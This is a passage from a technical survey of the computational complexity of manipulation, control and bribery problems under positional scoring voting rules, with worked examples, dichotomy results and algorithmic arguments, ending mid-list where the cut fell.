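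In *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) study approval voting, where each voter may approve any number of candidates. They require p to be the only winner. With m candidates, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a set of voters to add whose size is within a factor proportional to log m of the smallest possible. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly.

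The algorithm also works for every 2-valued scoring rule, since k-approval ballots are approval ballots with exactly k approvals. The proof of the limit on what algorithms can achieve does not apply to these rules, because it needs voters who approve different numbers of candidates. Under 3-veto, a simple method gives a much better guarantee. The organiser repeatedly adds any voter who does not veto p and who vetoes a rival that must receive more vetoes for p to win. Each added voter supplies at least one needed veto, and no voter can supply more than three, so the organiser adds at most three times as many voters as necessary.

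Covering fails when a ballot can bring p closer to one rival and put p further behind another, as under (3, 1, ..., 1, 0). The proof for this rule does not depend on how many voters the organiser may add, because the x's alone limit the number of triples. It is therefore NP-hard to find a set of additional voters of any size that elects p, and no approximation algorithm exists unless P = NP. Bui and colleagues use the same kind of argument to rule out approximation for the rule that elects only Condorcet winners.

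The number of distinct values therefore affects approximation, since rules with two values always allow a logarithmic guarantee, while some rules with three allow none. Bui and colleagues propose, as future work, a full classification of control problems by how well algorithms can approximate them.

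## Coalitions when the scores take few distinct values, 2016

In 2016 Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that coalitional manipulation by voters of equal weight is in P for any rule whose scoring vectors have at most K distinct values, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number of candidates. Control by adding voters, however, is NP-complete under 4-approval, which has only two distinct values. Manipulation is much easier because manipulators write their own ballots instead of choosing from a fixed pool.

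The rule need not be pure, so its vectors for different numbers of candidates can be unrelated, as long as a program can compute each one in polynomial time. A rule could use 2-approval for even numbers of candidates and (m, 1, ..., 1, 0) for odd ones. The theorem also covers k-approval and k-veto for any k, baseball's award points and Formula 1's scale. It does not cover Borda or Dowdall, which have as many distinct values as candidates. Betzler and colleagues had proved the problem NP-hard for Borda even with two manipulators.

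Coalitional manipulation is the possible winner problem with some ballots blank and the rest complete. Blank ballots make the problem much easier to solve. Finding possible winners is NP-complete under 2-approval, because a partly filled ballot can allow one candidate a point only if another gets one too. A blank ballot requires only that each candidate take exactly one place.

### Two values need only counting

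Zuckerman and his co-authors had already found polynomial-time algorithms for k-approval and k-veto. The scheduling method of Xia and colleagues also gives one for k-approval, because all positions that score zero become machines of the same speed.

Suppose two manipulators want p to beat a, b, c and d under 3-approval. Both approve p, which fixes p's final total, and each must also approve two other candidates. If a can take two more points without passing p, b and c can take one each, and d can take none, then approving a and b on one ballot and a and c on the other works. If instead a can take three points, b one, and c and d none, the total is still four, but a can get only one point per ballot. The manipulators can then place only three of their four remaining approvals safely, so p loses.

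A coalition of n manipulators succeeds exactly when no rival is already above p's final total and the rivals can together take all the approvals left to give. Each rival can take n approvals or the number it can receive without passing p's final total, whichever is smaller.

The same count works for (2, 1, ..., 1, 0). Manipulators can always rank p first, giving p the 2, so they only have to choose whom to rank last, as under veto. Counting is not enough when the positions below first have three different scores.

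### Keeping the strongest rival out of last place

The rule (3, ..., 3, 1, 0) is an example. Subtracting 3 from every score gives (0, ..., 0, −2, −3), so a ballot costs its last candidate three points and its second-to-last candidate two. Suppose there are five candidates and six sincere voters, whose ballots end as follows:

| Second-to-last | Last | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| p | a | 1 |
| b | p | 1 |
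| p | d | 1 |
| b | d | 1 |
| c | d | 2 |

Candidate p has −7 points, a has −3, b and c have −4 each, and d has −12. Candidate a leads p by 4 points, and b and c each lead p by 3. Two manipulators rank p first, which leaves p at −7. They can use their two last places and two second-to-last places to lower the other candidates' scores.

Those four places take away 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 points, which equals the sum of the three leads, so the manipulators must use every point. They can take exactly 4 points from a only by ranking a second-to-last twice, so b and c must each come last once. The ballots p > d > c > a > b and p > d > b > a > c do this, and p, a, b and c all finish on −7.

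Hemaspaandra and Schnoor use these leads of 4, 3 and 3 to show that the obvious greedy method fails. A greedy manipulator ranks a, the strongest rival, last and one of the others, say b, second-to-last. The leads are then 1 for a, 1 for b and 3 for c. The other manipulator has to rank c last and can rank only one of a and b second-to-last, so the other still beats p by a point.

Never ranking the strongest rival last would not help either. If the leads of a, b and c were 5, 2 and 3, they would again add up to 10, but a would have to come last on one ballot and second-to-last on the other. The right place for a rival depends on how its lead and the others' leads can be written as sums of twos and threes.

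### From ballots to counts

The algorithm avoids choosing ballots at all until the end. For a rule (0, ..., 0, −g, −h), where h is at least g, it asks only how often each rival should take each penalty place. Let u be the number of manipulators who rank a given rival second-to-last, and v the number who rank it last. If n manipulators can make p win, their ballots give every rival a pair (u, v) that meets four conditions:

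1. For each rival, u + v is at most n, because no ballot ranks a rival in two places.
2. The u's of all the rivals add up to n, because each ballot has one second-to-last place.
3. The v's add up to n, because each ballot has one last place.
4. For each rival, g·u + h·v is at least its lead over p.

It is less obvious that all counts meeting these conditions can come from real ballots. With the leads of 5, 2 and 3, the counts are (1, 1) for a, (1, 0) for b and (0, 1) for c. If the first manipulator ranks b second-to-last and c last, both choices agree with the counts, but a must then fill both the last and the second-to-last place on the one remaining ballot, which is impossible. Ranking a second-to-last and c last on one ballot, and b second-to-last and a last on the other, produces the required counts.

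Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that a good choice always exists. Davies and her co-authors had used it in the same way for the Borda rule. By this theorem, one can pick a different member from each set in a list if and only if, for every t, any t of the sets together contain at least t distinct members.

Here there is one set for each place below first on the next ballot, containing the rivals who still have to take a place of that kind on some ballot. A place with no penalty also counts as a kind, and a rival with counts u and v takes n − u − v such places. Every rival therefore has exactly n places to take, one on each ballot.

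Any t of the places have to be filled t·n times over all n ballots, and only rivals in the t corresponding sets can fill them. Each rival fills only n places in total, so the sets together must contain at least t rivals. This is the condition in Hall's theorem, so one can assign each place on the ballot to a different rival who still needs a place of that kind.

That assignment is one manipulator's ballot. Every rival then has n − 1 places left to take on the remaining n − 1 ballots, so the same argument produces the next ballot, and repeating it produces the rest.

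In their general proof, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor apply Hall's theorem only to the penalty places. This leaves a small gap, because the argument then allows the bad first ballot above, which puts a in neither penalty place. Applying the theorem to the places with no penalty as well closes the gap. Their separate proof for two penalties avoids the problem by making each new ballot give a penalty place to every rival whose u and v add up to the number of ballots left. There are never more than two such rivals.

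### Filling a table, rival by rival

The algorithm still has to find the counts. Trying every combination would take too long, since each of the m − 1 rivals has many possible pairs of counts. But once the algorithm has dealt with some of the rivals, the others are affected only by how many second-to-last and last places have been taken, not by who took them.

The algorithm goes through the rivals in any order and keeps a list of pairs (i, j). A pair is on the list if the manipulators can remove the leads of all rivals so far by giving them exactly i second-to-last places and j last places. For each new rival, the algorithm adds to every pair on the list each (u, v) that removes this rival's lead, as long as u + v and both entries of the new pair are at most n. The manipulators can succeed if (n, n) is on the list at the end.

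In the example with leads of 4, 3 and 3, candidate a can lose its lead through (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). Candidates b and c can lose theirs through any of these or (0, 1), but not through (1, 0), which removes only two points. Candidate d is already behind p, so it doesn't need to lose any points.

| Rivals dealt with | Places used: (second-to-last, last) |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| a | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
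| a, b | (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) |
| a, b, c | (2, 2) |
| a, b, c, d | (2, 2) |

The final list contains (2, 2), so p can win, and the algorithm works backwards to find out how. Only (2, 1) leaves enough places for c, which must then come last once. (2, 1) arises only if a takes both second-to-last places and b then comes last once. The greedy choice, ranking a last once, gives (1, 1) in the row for a. This leads to (1, 2) and (2, 2) in the next row, and neither leaves room for c.

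For n manipulators, a list has at most (n + 1)² pairs, and each rival can take its places in at most (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 ways. With 20 candidates and ten manipulators, the algorithm needs at most 121 × 66 × 19, or about 150,000, steps. The earlier algorithm for weighted veto elections also listed the totals that the manipulators could reach, but its list could be as long as the sum of the weights. When every manipulator counts once, no entry exceeds n. This bound is polynomial only if the input lists the manipulators one by one, so another method is needed if the input gives only their number in digits.

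The length of the list doesn't depend on the sizes of the penalties or the leads. These sizes matter only when checking whether a pair (u, v) removes a lead, which takes one multiplication and comparison even if the penalties are 1 and a million. By contrast, an organiser's problem of adding voters is easy for (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) but hard for (3, 1, ..., 1, 0), although each vector gives equal scores to the same positions.

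The table also gives exact answers in some cases where the scheduling method of Xia and colleagues does badly. That method may use up to m − 2 more manipulators than necessary, and their examples of large gaps between split and whole ballots all have three distinct values. One example has five candidates and the vector (59, 59, 59, 58, 0), with each of the four rivals leading p by 15 points. A single manipulator who could split a vote equally among four ballots would rank each rival last on one and second-to-last on another. Each rival would then lose 59/4 + 1/4 = 15 points relative to p, exactly enough to erase the lead.

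With whole ballots, three manipulators can't succeed, because at least one rival is never ranked last and so loses at most 3 points. Four manipulators can succeed by ranking each rival last on one ballot and second-to-last on another. The scores in this family grow with the number of candidates but never take more than three distinct values, so the 2016 theorem applies to every vector in it. The method finds the smallest coalition that succeeds by filling the table for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one does.

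### Any fixed number of values

With more values, each rival needs one count for each value among the places below first. The conditions are still that each rival takes n places in all, that each value fills as many places as it has on the n ballots, and that the penalties remove every lead. Hall's theorem still applies, because the argument does not depend on how many kinds of place there are.

Each table entry must now record how many places of each value the rivals processed so far have used. The algorithm can leave out one value, preferably the one that fills the most places, because the rivals take whatever places remain. With K distinct values, an entry therefore has at most K − 1 numbers.

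Each of these numbers is at most the total number of places of that value on all the manipulators' ballots, which is less than m·n. So the table has at most (mn)^(K−1) entries for each rival. From each entry, the algorithm tries every way for the next rival to divide its places among the values, and there are at most (n + 1)^(K−1) of those. With m − 1 rivals, the number of steps is at most

m · (mn)^(K−1) · (n + 1)^(K−1),

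which grows roughly like m^K · n^(2K−2). This is polynomial for each fixed K, but every additional value adds a dimension to the table and raises the exponent. The bound is generous for rules such as Formula 1's, where most values fill only one place. A more exact count for 30 candidates and ten manipulators gives:

| Rule | Distinct values | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 2s, ten 1s, ten 0s | 3 | 18 million |
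| Six blocks of five equal scores | 6 | 24 trillion |
| Formula 1 | 11 | 6,000 trillion |
| Borda | 30 | 2 × 10^39 |

An ordinary computer can handle the top row in seconds, and a careful program would take fewer steps than any of the counts listed. Still, the theorem is more useful as a classification than as a method for manipulating an election with eleven distinct scores.

Borda has m distinct score values, so the exponent grows with the number of candidates and the bound is no longer polynomial. Even with two manipulators, the table can have 3^(m−2) entries. Hall's theorem still turns any suitable counts into ballots, so the only difficulty is finding the counts. The Borda hardness proofs rely on a problem of this kind, in which one must find two rows of numbers with given column sums.

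### Rules whose number of values grows slowly

Many scoring rules have more than a constant number of distinct values but fewer than one per candidate. A pure rule never loses a value when candidates join, so its number of values either stops growing or grows without limit. Some rules whose number of values grows without limit still have far fewer values than Borda.

The rule that Xia and colleagues built for their 2010 hardness proof already uses far fewer distinct scores than Borda. For each whole number q, it has a scoring vector for 8q² + 1 candidates. First place earns 10q points. The next places come in blocks of 2q, worth 10q − 1, 10q − 2 and so on down to 9q. Then 2q² places earn 7q each and another 2q² earn 3q each. The remaining places are again in blocks of 2q, worth q, q − 1 and so on down to 1. The vector therefore has 2q + 3 distinct values, which is about the square root of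 m/2 for m candidates. With 801 candidates, there are only 23. Manipulation under this rule is NP-complete even with two manipulators.

The construction relies heavily on the large gap between 7q and 3q. The candidates who matter all start so close to p's final total that a place worth 7q or more would put any of them ahead of p. They therefore have to share the lower half of the ballot, where the scores from 1 to q encode a number puzzle. Candidates with no chance of winning fill the upper half.

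The proof still seems to work if one adds a very long block of places worth 7q and enough hopeless candidates to fill them. The number of distinct scores could then grow as slowly as the tenth or hundredth root of m, so this kind of hardness probably holds for any fixed positive power of m, however small.

The running time changes for rules with fewer distinct scores, such as one whose score drops by one point at places 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With 15 candidates, its vector is (3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, ..., 0). The rule has 10 distinct scores for a thousand candidates and 20 for a million. The table then takes a number of steps whose exponent grows like the logarithm of m. This running time is called quasi-polynomial, and it grows faster than any fixed power of m but much more slowly than 2^m. For m = 1,024, m raised to the power log m (to base 2) is 2^100, while 2^m is 2^1024.

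Hemaspaandra and Schnoor say that their method gives quasi-polynomial algorithms when the scores are small enough and grow slowly enough. By the count above, it is enough for the number of distinct values to grow slowly, and the size of the scores matters little.

If manipulation under such a rule were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, because a reduction lengthens the input at most polynomially. Few researchers expect that. But nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for these rules in general either. These manipulation problems may be neither in P nor NP-complete, and Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that such problems exist in NP unless P = NP.

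Hemaspaandra and Schnoor therefore conjecture that manipulation has no dichotomy theorem for pure scoring rules, and that different rules have different intermediate complexities. A rule whose score drops only at places 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, illustrates how such a range might arise. Its exponent grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of m, and a ballot needs more than four billion candidates to contain a seventh value. The theorem still does not cover this rule, because the number of values has no limit.

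The conjecture has two weak points. First, some rules with a growing number of values may have a polynomial-time method. Borda's hardness makes a general greedy method unlikely, but it doesn't exclude one that exploits the scores of a particular rule. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's first goal was to prove, under a reasonable assumption, that only the rules with a bounded number of values are in P, or to find a counterexample. Second, a quasi-polynomial algorithm shows only that a problem is probably not NP-complete. Showing that it is also outside P would take a different kind of evidence, and they offer none for any specific rule.

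No one seems to have settled the conjecture since 2016. Researchers who later studied general scoring rules, such as Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, have looked for good approximations rather than a classification.

The Dowdall rule is one of the open cases. Its scores all differ, so the table is as large as Borda's. The Borda hardness proofs do not carry over directly, because they need scores that fall in equal steps, while Dowdall's steps are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Much further down the ballot, the steps are almost equal, and those between places 1,001 and 1,010 differ from one another by less than 2%. A reduction that used only such places, with candidates who cannot win filling the thousand above, could perhaps imitate the Borda proof. Nobody appears to have published one, so NP-completeness for Dowdall is a natural guess but remains unproven.

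### Can the number of values leave the exponent?

For rules with a bounded number of values, a further question is whether the degree of the polynomial must rise with K. A better algorithm would run in time f(K) times a fixed power of the input size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. The running time for a rule with eleven values would then have a larger constant factor than for a rule with three, but would grow at the same rate with the size of the election.

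The best evidence comes from Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, who restate manipulation as a scheduling problem, with the roles of jobs and machines reversed from the version of Xia and colleagues. Each rival is a machine, whose deadline is the number of points the rival can receive without passing p. Each place below first on each manipulator's ballot is a job, whose length is the score for that place. The manipulators can make p win if and only if the jobs can be assigned so that every job finishes by its machine's deadline and no machine has more than n jobs. A vector with few distinct values gives few different job lengths.

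Koutecký and Zink (2020), in *Complexity of Scheduling Few Types of Jobs on Related and Unrelated Machines*, study this kind of scheduling without the limit of n jobs per machine. They solve it with nearly the same table, in about m·N^(2K) steps for m machines and N jobs of K different lengths. They also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in K when the machines run at different speeds, which is equivalent to giving them different deadlines. The exponent therefore probably has to depend on K, even when all the numbers in the input are small. If all the machines are identical, the exponent need not depend on K. In an election, that would correspond to rivals who are all level with one another.

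The negative result does not quite apply to voting. In the hard examples, every machine receives the same number of jobs, just as every rival takes one place on each ballot. But an election with n manipulators also requires the number of jobs of each length to be a multiple of n, and the examples do not satisfy this. The job lengths also grow with the size of the example. That would be acceptable if the scoring vector were part of the input, or if the rule were not pure and changed its scores as candidates joined. But a pure rule with a bounded number of values uses the same few scores once there are enough candidates.

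For that case, another result by Koutecký and Zink suggests the opposite. They can solve the scheduling problem in time L^(O(K²)) · m log m · (log N)², where L is the largest job length. K appears only in the exponent of L, and L is a constant for any given pure rule of this kind. Their method, a form of integer programming for many small blocks of variables linked by a few constraints, allows more than one constraint per machine, so the limit of n places per rival should fit as an additional constraint.

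If so, manipulation under each pure rule with a bounded number of values takes little more than linear time in the number of candidates, and K affects only the constant factor. But that constant is enormous. For Formula 1, K is 11 and the largest score is 25, and even if the O in the exponent hides no constant factor, 25^121 has 170 digits. The table would be far quicker, taking 6,000 trillion steps for 30 candidates and ten manipulators.

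## Deleting voters and bribing voters, 2016

An organiser who deletes voters can choose only from ballots already cast, so the task mirrors adding voters from a pool. A rule's *dual* reverses its scoring vector and changes the sign of every score. Deleting a ballot under a rule changes the gaps between candidates exactly as adding the reversed ballot would under the dual. This is because the candidate in i-th place loses si points when the ballot is deleted, and receives −si points under the dual for being i-th from the bottom of the reversed ballot.

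The Borda rule is its own dual, because (2, 1, 0) becomes (0, −1, −2), which is equivalent to (2, 1, 0). In the eleven-voter example, all three candidates tie whether the organiser deletes one b > c > a ballot or adds one a > c > b ballot. The dual of k-approval is k-veto, and the dual of (3, 2, 0, ..., 0) is (0, ..., 0, −2, −3). The rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) is its own dual.

### Why the algorithms carry over and the hardness proofs do not

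Adding voters under one rule corresponds to deleting voters under its dual rule, with some voters protected from deletion. The protected voters are needed because an organiser who adds voters cannot change the registered ballots. Ordinary deletion is the special case with no protected voters, so an algorithm for adding voters under the dual rule also solves deletion.

The hardness proofs for adding voters use the registered ballots to set the starting totals. An organiser who may delete any ballot might delete those instead and make p win without solving the puzzle that the proof encodes. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor therefore had to design starting ballots that are never worth deleting. They succeeded for every rule whose dual is hard for adding voters, and extended the result to bribery. For pure rules, deletion and bribery are both in P for the following rules and any equivalent to them:

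- k-approval with k at most 2
- k-veto with k at most 3
- every rule (0, ..., 0, −b, −a) with a at least b and b at least 0
- (2, 1, ..., 1, 0)

Both problems are NP-complete for every other pure rule. Lin had already classified k-approval and k-veto.

| Rule | Distinct values | Manipulation | Adding voters | Deleting or bribing voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 2-approval, veto, 2-veto | 2 | in P | in P | in P |
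| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | 3 | in P | in P | in P |
| 3-approval | 2 | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| 3-veto | 2 | in P | NP-complete | in P |
| (3, 2, 0, ..., 0) | 3 | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| (3, ..., 3, 1, 0) | 3 | in P | NP-complete | in P |
| (3, 1, ..., 1, 0) | 3 | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Borda | m | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under every positional scoring rule with four or more distinct scores, it is computationally hard to control an election's outcome by adding, deleting or bribing voters. With two or three distinct scores, the difficulty can depend on which method is used.

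The two 3-approval entries differ because ballots worth adding approve p and ballots worth deleting do not. A ballot worth adding therefore approves only two rivals, which is why matching works. A ballot worth deleting approves three rivals, so it can represent a triple. Under 3-veto the cases are reversed, since a ballot worth deleting vetoes p and only two rivals.

A short reduction for 3-approval starts from a version of the triples puzzle that Hemaspaandra and Schnoor prove NP-complete, in which each of 3q elements occurs in exactly three triples. For each triple, one voter approves its three elements, so every element has three points. Two more voters each approve p and two fillers of their own, so p has two points. The organiser may delete q voters. Deleting a voter who approves p would only hurt p. All 3q elements must lose a point so that none beats p, and no ballot gives points to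 more than three of them, so the q deleted ballots must contain every element exactly once.

The general proof for rules with many values is again a reduction from triples. It covers every pure rule whose third score is higher than its fourth from last for some number of candidates, which mirrors the condition for adding voters. In the election it builds, the rivals must lose the most points that q deletions can take from them. Every starting ballot gives these rivals fewer points than a triple's ballot does, so the organiser cannot delete a starting ballot and still remove enough points.

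### A chain of dummy candidates

Some rules make the starting ballots much harder to protect from deletion. Under (1, 0, ..., 0, −2), which is equivalent to (3, 2, ..., 2, 0), a proof may need a rival c to start with one more point. The obvious way to add it is a ballot with c first, a dummy candidate d1 last and p in the middle, but the organiser wants to delete such ballots because that takes a point from c.

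Hemaspaandra and Schnoor prevent the deletion by making it require too many others. They set the totals so that the dummy candidates d1 and d2 are level with p. Deleting the ballot gives d1 two points, which puts it ahead of p. Only deleting ballots that rank d1 first takes points from it, one point per ballot, so two must be deleted. These ballots all rank d2 last, so deleting two of them gives d2 four points. Four ballots that rank d2 first and d3 last must then be deleted, then eight more, and so on.

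Suppose the organiser may delete up to 100 voters. With seven dummies, deleting the first ballot forces 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 more deletions, so the organiser cannot delete it. If p has two points, the chain needs 4, 10, 22, 46, 94 and 190 ballots at its successive links to keep the first six dummies level with p. Protecting one ballot therefore takes 366 others. Each additional link roughly doubles both this number and the number of forced deletions, so the number of links needed is only about the logarithm of the organiser's limit, and the election stays polynomial in size.

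If a first place adds more points than a last place subtracts, as in (2, 0, ..., 0, −1), one deletion is enough to repair the damage to each dummy, but it damages the next one. The number of deletions forced at each dummy therefore doesn't grow along the chain, and a chain with one more dummy than the organiser's deletion limit is long enough.

### Bribery as deletion followed by manipulation

A briber who rewrites k ballots deletes k voters and then adds k manipulators. Even if both steps are easy on their own, choosing the best deletion first and the best new ballots second can fail. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor give an example under (0, ..., 0, −1, −3) with seven candidates and seven voters, whose ballots end as follows:

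| Second-to-last | Last | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| p | a | 1 |
| p | b | 1 |
| p | c | 1 |
| e | f | 2 |
| f | e | 2 |

Candidates p, a, b and c have −3 points each, e and f have −8 each, and d has 0. The briber may change one ballot and needs to take three points from d.

Deletion alone can help p only if the deleted ballot ranks p second-to-last. If the briber picks the ballot ending p > a, p rises to −2 but a rises to 0. The new ballot must then lower both a and d by at least two points, but it lowers only its last-ranked candidate by that much, so p loses. The ballots ending p > b and p > c fail in the same way.

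Deleting a ballot that ends e > f does not by itself help p. It raises only the scores of e and f, which are too far behind to matter, but the briber can then replace the deleted ballot with one that puts p first and d last. This leaves p, a, b, c and d tied on −3, so p is among the winners.

A briber may therefore have to rewrite ballots that don't rank p low, and trying every set of such ballots would take too long. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor show that the briber never needs to rewrite more than a bounded number of them. Under the rule in the example, suppose the briber has changed many ballots that rank p above the last two places and left many that rank p second-to-last unchanged. If three of the unchanged ballots have different candidates last, deleting them raises p by three points and no rival by more than three. Deleting three ballots that rank p above the last two places never helps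 p, so the briber can change the three unchanged ballots instead. If no three unchanged ballots have different candidates last, they have at most two different candidates in last place. One of these candidates is last so often that it is far behind p, so the briber can safely change a ballot that ranks it last.

The algorithm tries every small set of ballots that rank p above the last two places. For each set, it fills in a table like the one for manipulation. This table also records how many ballots the briber changes among those that rank p last and those that rank p second-to-last.

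Bribery under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) does not need this search. The briber starts with ballots that rank p last, then changes those that rank p in the middle, and puts p first on every changed ballot. This fixes p's final total. Deleting a ballot with x first and y last moves a point from x to y, and each new ballot takes a point from the candidate it ranks last. The flow algorithm for adding voters can handle both the deletions and the new ballots, with one extra edge of capacity k for the points that the k new ballots remove.

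A proof that bribery is hard must ensure that the briber can't use the new ballots to avoid solving the puzzle. For 3-approval, adjusting the totals in the reduction above is enough. Each triple's voter is replaced with F voters who cast the same ballot, so every element has 3F points, and p starts with 3F − q − 1. The q new ballots all approve p and two fillers, which raises p's total to 3F − 1, so every element must again lose a point. For rules with several low scores, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor add blocking candidates with so many points that the briber has to put them in the low places of every new ballot.

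### Voters who cannot be bribed

Protecting some voters never changes whether deletion is easy or hard, because deletion with protected voters is equivalent to adding voters under the dual rule. Bribery, by contrast, is in P under (0, ..., 0, −1, −2), but Hemaspaandra and Schnoor prove that it becomes NP-complete if the input marks some voters as unbribable.

The reason seems to be that under this rule, a candidate whom no voter ranks in the last two places already has the top score. If p is losing, some ballots must rank p in those places, and the algorithm can switch to those ballots. If none of them can be bribed, the briber must choose among ballots that rank two rivals in the last two places. The briber may need every low place on k new ballots to hold down strong rivals, and so must change exactly k ballots. Changing each one gives back two points to one rival and one point to another.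 This closely resembles adding exactly k voters under (2, 1, 0, ..., 0), which is also NP-complete.

Prices can have the same effect, since a price above the budget makes a voter unbribable. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023) prove in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery* that bribery with prices is NP-complete for 3-veto, where bribery without prices is in P. In their reduction, each triple has one voter, with price 1, who vetoes its three elements. Every element occurs in three triples, and the budget is q. Candidate p has two vetoes from voters the briber cannot afford, and 3q dummies have one veto each. For p to win, each dummy needs a second veto, which takes all 3q vetoes on the q new ballots. No element can then lose more than one of its three vetoes, so the bribed voters' triples must contain every element exactly once.

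For 2-veto, bribery with prices is in P, although Bredereck and Talmon had claimed in 2016 that it was NP-complete. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found a counterexample to their reduction, and the two authors confirmed the error. One difficulty for an algorithm is that the best voters to bribe may not be those who veto p. Suppose nine voters cast these vetoes, and the budget is 3:

| Vetoes | Voters | Price each |
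|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| b and c | 2 | 1 |
| b and p | 2 | 1 |
| c and p | 4 | 2 |

Candidate a has one veto, b has five, and c and p have six each. The briber can afford at most two voters who veto p, so p keeps at least four vetoes. Candidate a then needs at least three more for p to win, so the briber must change at least three ballots. The briber pays both voters who veto b and p, and one who vetoes b and c, to veto a and b instead. Then a and p have four vetoes each and b and c have five each, so p is among the winners.

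The algorithm represents each voter as an edge between the two candidates that voter vetoes, weighted by the price of bribing the voter, and looks for a cheapest matching that meets certain totals. It repeats this for every possible number of bribed voters who veto p and every possible number who do not.

### Replacing voters

In a parliament, the number of voters is fixed, so an organiser who removes a member must bring in another. In control by replacing voters, the organiser may swap up to k registered voters for as many unregistered ones. Erdélyi and colleagues surveyed control problems in 2021 and left one case open, replacing voters under 2-approval. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm for this case followed in 2022, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra gave a deterministic one in 2023.

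In the example, two registered voters approve p and b, two approve a and b, and one approves b and c. Among the unregistered voters, two approve a and c, one approves b and c, and one approves p and a. The organiser may replace up to three voters, so the final election must have exactly five voters, including at least two of the original five. Keeping p's supporters and adding as many more as possible is always safe, so p will finish with three points, and no rival may have more.

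Matching problems can become much harder when the matching must contain an exact number of ballots. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra avoid this difficulty by adding a filler dot. The four rivals have room for 3 points each, or 12 in total, and five ballots use 10. The filler dot is connected to every rival and must take up exactly the remaining 2 points. If every dot has to be exactly full, the matching must contain exactly five ballots.

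Registered voters' lines have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, so the heaviest matching keeps as many registered voters as possible. Here it keeps the two voters who approve p and b, and adds the two who approve a and c and the one who approves p and a. Candidates p and a finish with three points each, and b and c with two each.

The method also works when every replacement has a price. It therefore also solves bribery with prices under 2-approval, since bribing a voter is the same as replacing them when the unregistered pool contains enough free copies of every possible ballot. With these results, the complexity of the standard control and bribery problems is known for k-approval and k-veto.

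### Why manipulation is never the harder problem

The dichotomy implies that, for every pure scoring rule, manipulation reduces to deletion and also to bribery.

The proof compares the lists of easy rules rather than translating manipulation problems directly. If deletion is NP-complete for a rule, every problem in NP, including manipulation, reduces to deletion. If deletion is in P, the rule is on the list above and has at most three distinct values. By the theorem on rules with few values, manipulation is then also in P, so it reduces trivially to any problem that has both yes and no instances. The same argument works for bribery.

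The corollary therefore depends on the theorem about few values. It also holds for rules whose number of values grows slowly, for which manipulation may be neither in P nor NP-complete. Deleting voters and bribing voters are NP-complete for all these rules, so these two problems have a dichotomy even if manipulation does not.

With weighted voters and a fixed list of candidates, by contrast, manipulation is the harder problem under veto and 2-approval.

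### Bribing a fraction of a voter

The hardness proofs for deletion and bribery rely on voters being indivisible. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of voters with a distribution over types. Voters of one type have the same ranking and the same price, and a briber may buy any fraction of a type.

In the 3-approval puzzle above, the organiser could then delete one third of the voter for each triple. These deletions add up to q voters and lower every element from three points to two, so p wins even if the puzzle has no solution.

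Koutecký and colleagues prove that deletion and bribery with prices are in P in this model for every scoring rule, including Borda. For deletion, the unknowns are the fractions of each voter type to delete, and p's lead over each rival is a linear function of them, so finding the cheapest plan is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

For bribery, a new ballot could be any of the m! rankings. These are too many to list, so the algorithm considers a ranking only when it could improve the plan. At each stage, the linear program gives every rival a weight, which measures the value of increasing p's lead over that rival. The best new ballot ranks p first and the rivals in order of increasing weight. The algorithm can therefore find this ballot by sorting for any scoring vector, however many distinct values it has.

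With t types and m candidates, the cheapest plan needs at most t + m − 1 combinations of a type and a ballot. Rounding to whole voters therefore misplaces fewer than t + m − 1 voters. The continuous model should be a good guide when millions of voters fall into a few dozen types, but it is of little use for a committee in which every member has a different ranking. The known hardness proofs also require many different ballots.

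The number of values matters again in *swap bribery*, where the briber pays for every pair of candidates whose order changes on a ballot. With arbitrary prices for each pair, the continuous problem remains NP-hard for Borda, even if only one type of voter can be bribed. Very high prices can rule out certain changes of order, which leaves the briber with an NP-hard scheduling problem in which some jobs must come before others.

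Under k-approval, scores depend only on which candidates each voter approves, so each type has at most about m^k ballots to consider. The continuous problem is therefore in P for every fixed k, although the exponent in the running time probably has to depend on k.

If every swap costs the same for every voter, the continuous problem for Borda is in P, while the ordinary one is NP-complete. With equal costs, a briber can do no better than move p up the ballots and leave the rivals in their original order. This argument fails if swaps cost the same within each type but more for some types than for others, and the complexity for Borda is then open.

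## Fixed candidate lists and compact vote counts, 2009 to 2019

Sorting voters into types also helps when voters can only be bought whole, provided the election has few candidates. With m candidates, an organiser only has to decide how many voters with each of the m! rankings to add or delete. For four candidates, that is 24 numbers, however many people vote.

Trying every combination of these numbers takes polynomial time for fixed m, but the exponent is very large. For bribery with prices, Faliszewski and colleagues count up to n^(2·m!) combinations for n voters, which gives an exponent of 48 with four candidates. They call the running time "disappointing". In the 2009 journal version of their bribery paper, they give a better method for voters without prices.

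### Elections as integer programs

Integer linear programming is the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It is NP-complete in general, but Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that it is in P for any fixed number of unknowns.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra write out the program for control by adding voters. Number the rankings from 1 to m!. Let ri be the number of registered voters with ranking i, and ui the number of unregistered ones. The unknown xi is the number of voters with ranking i whom the organiser adds. Candidate p can win if some whole numbers satisfy these conditions:

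1. Each xi lies between 0 and ui.
2. The xi add up to at most k.
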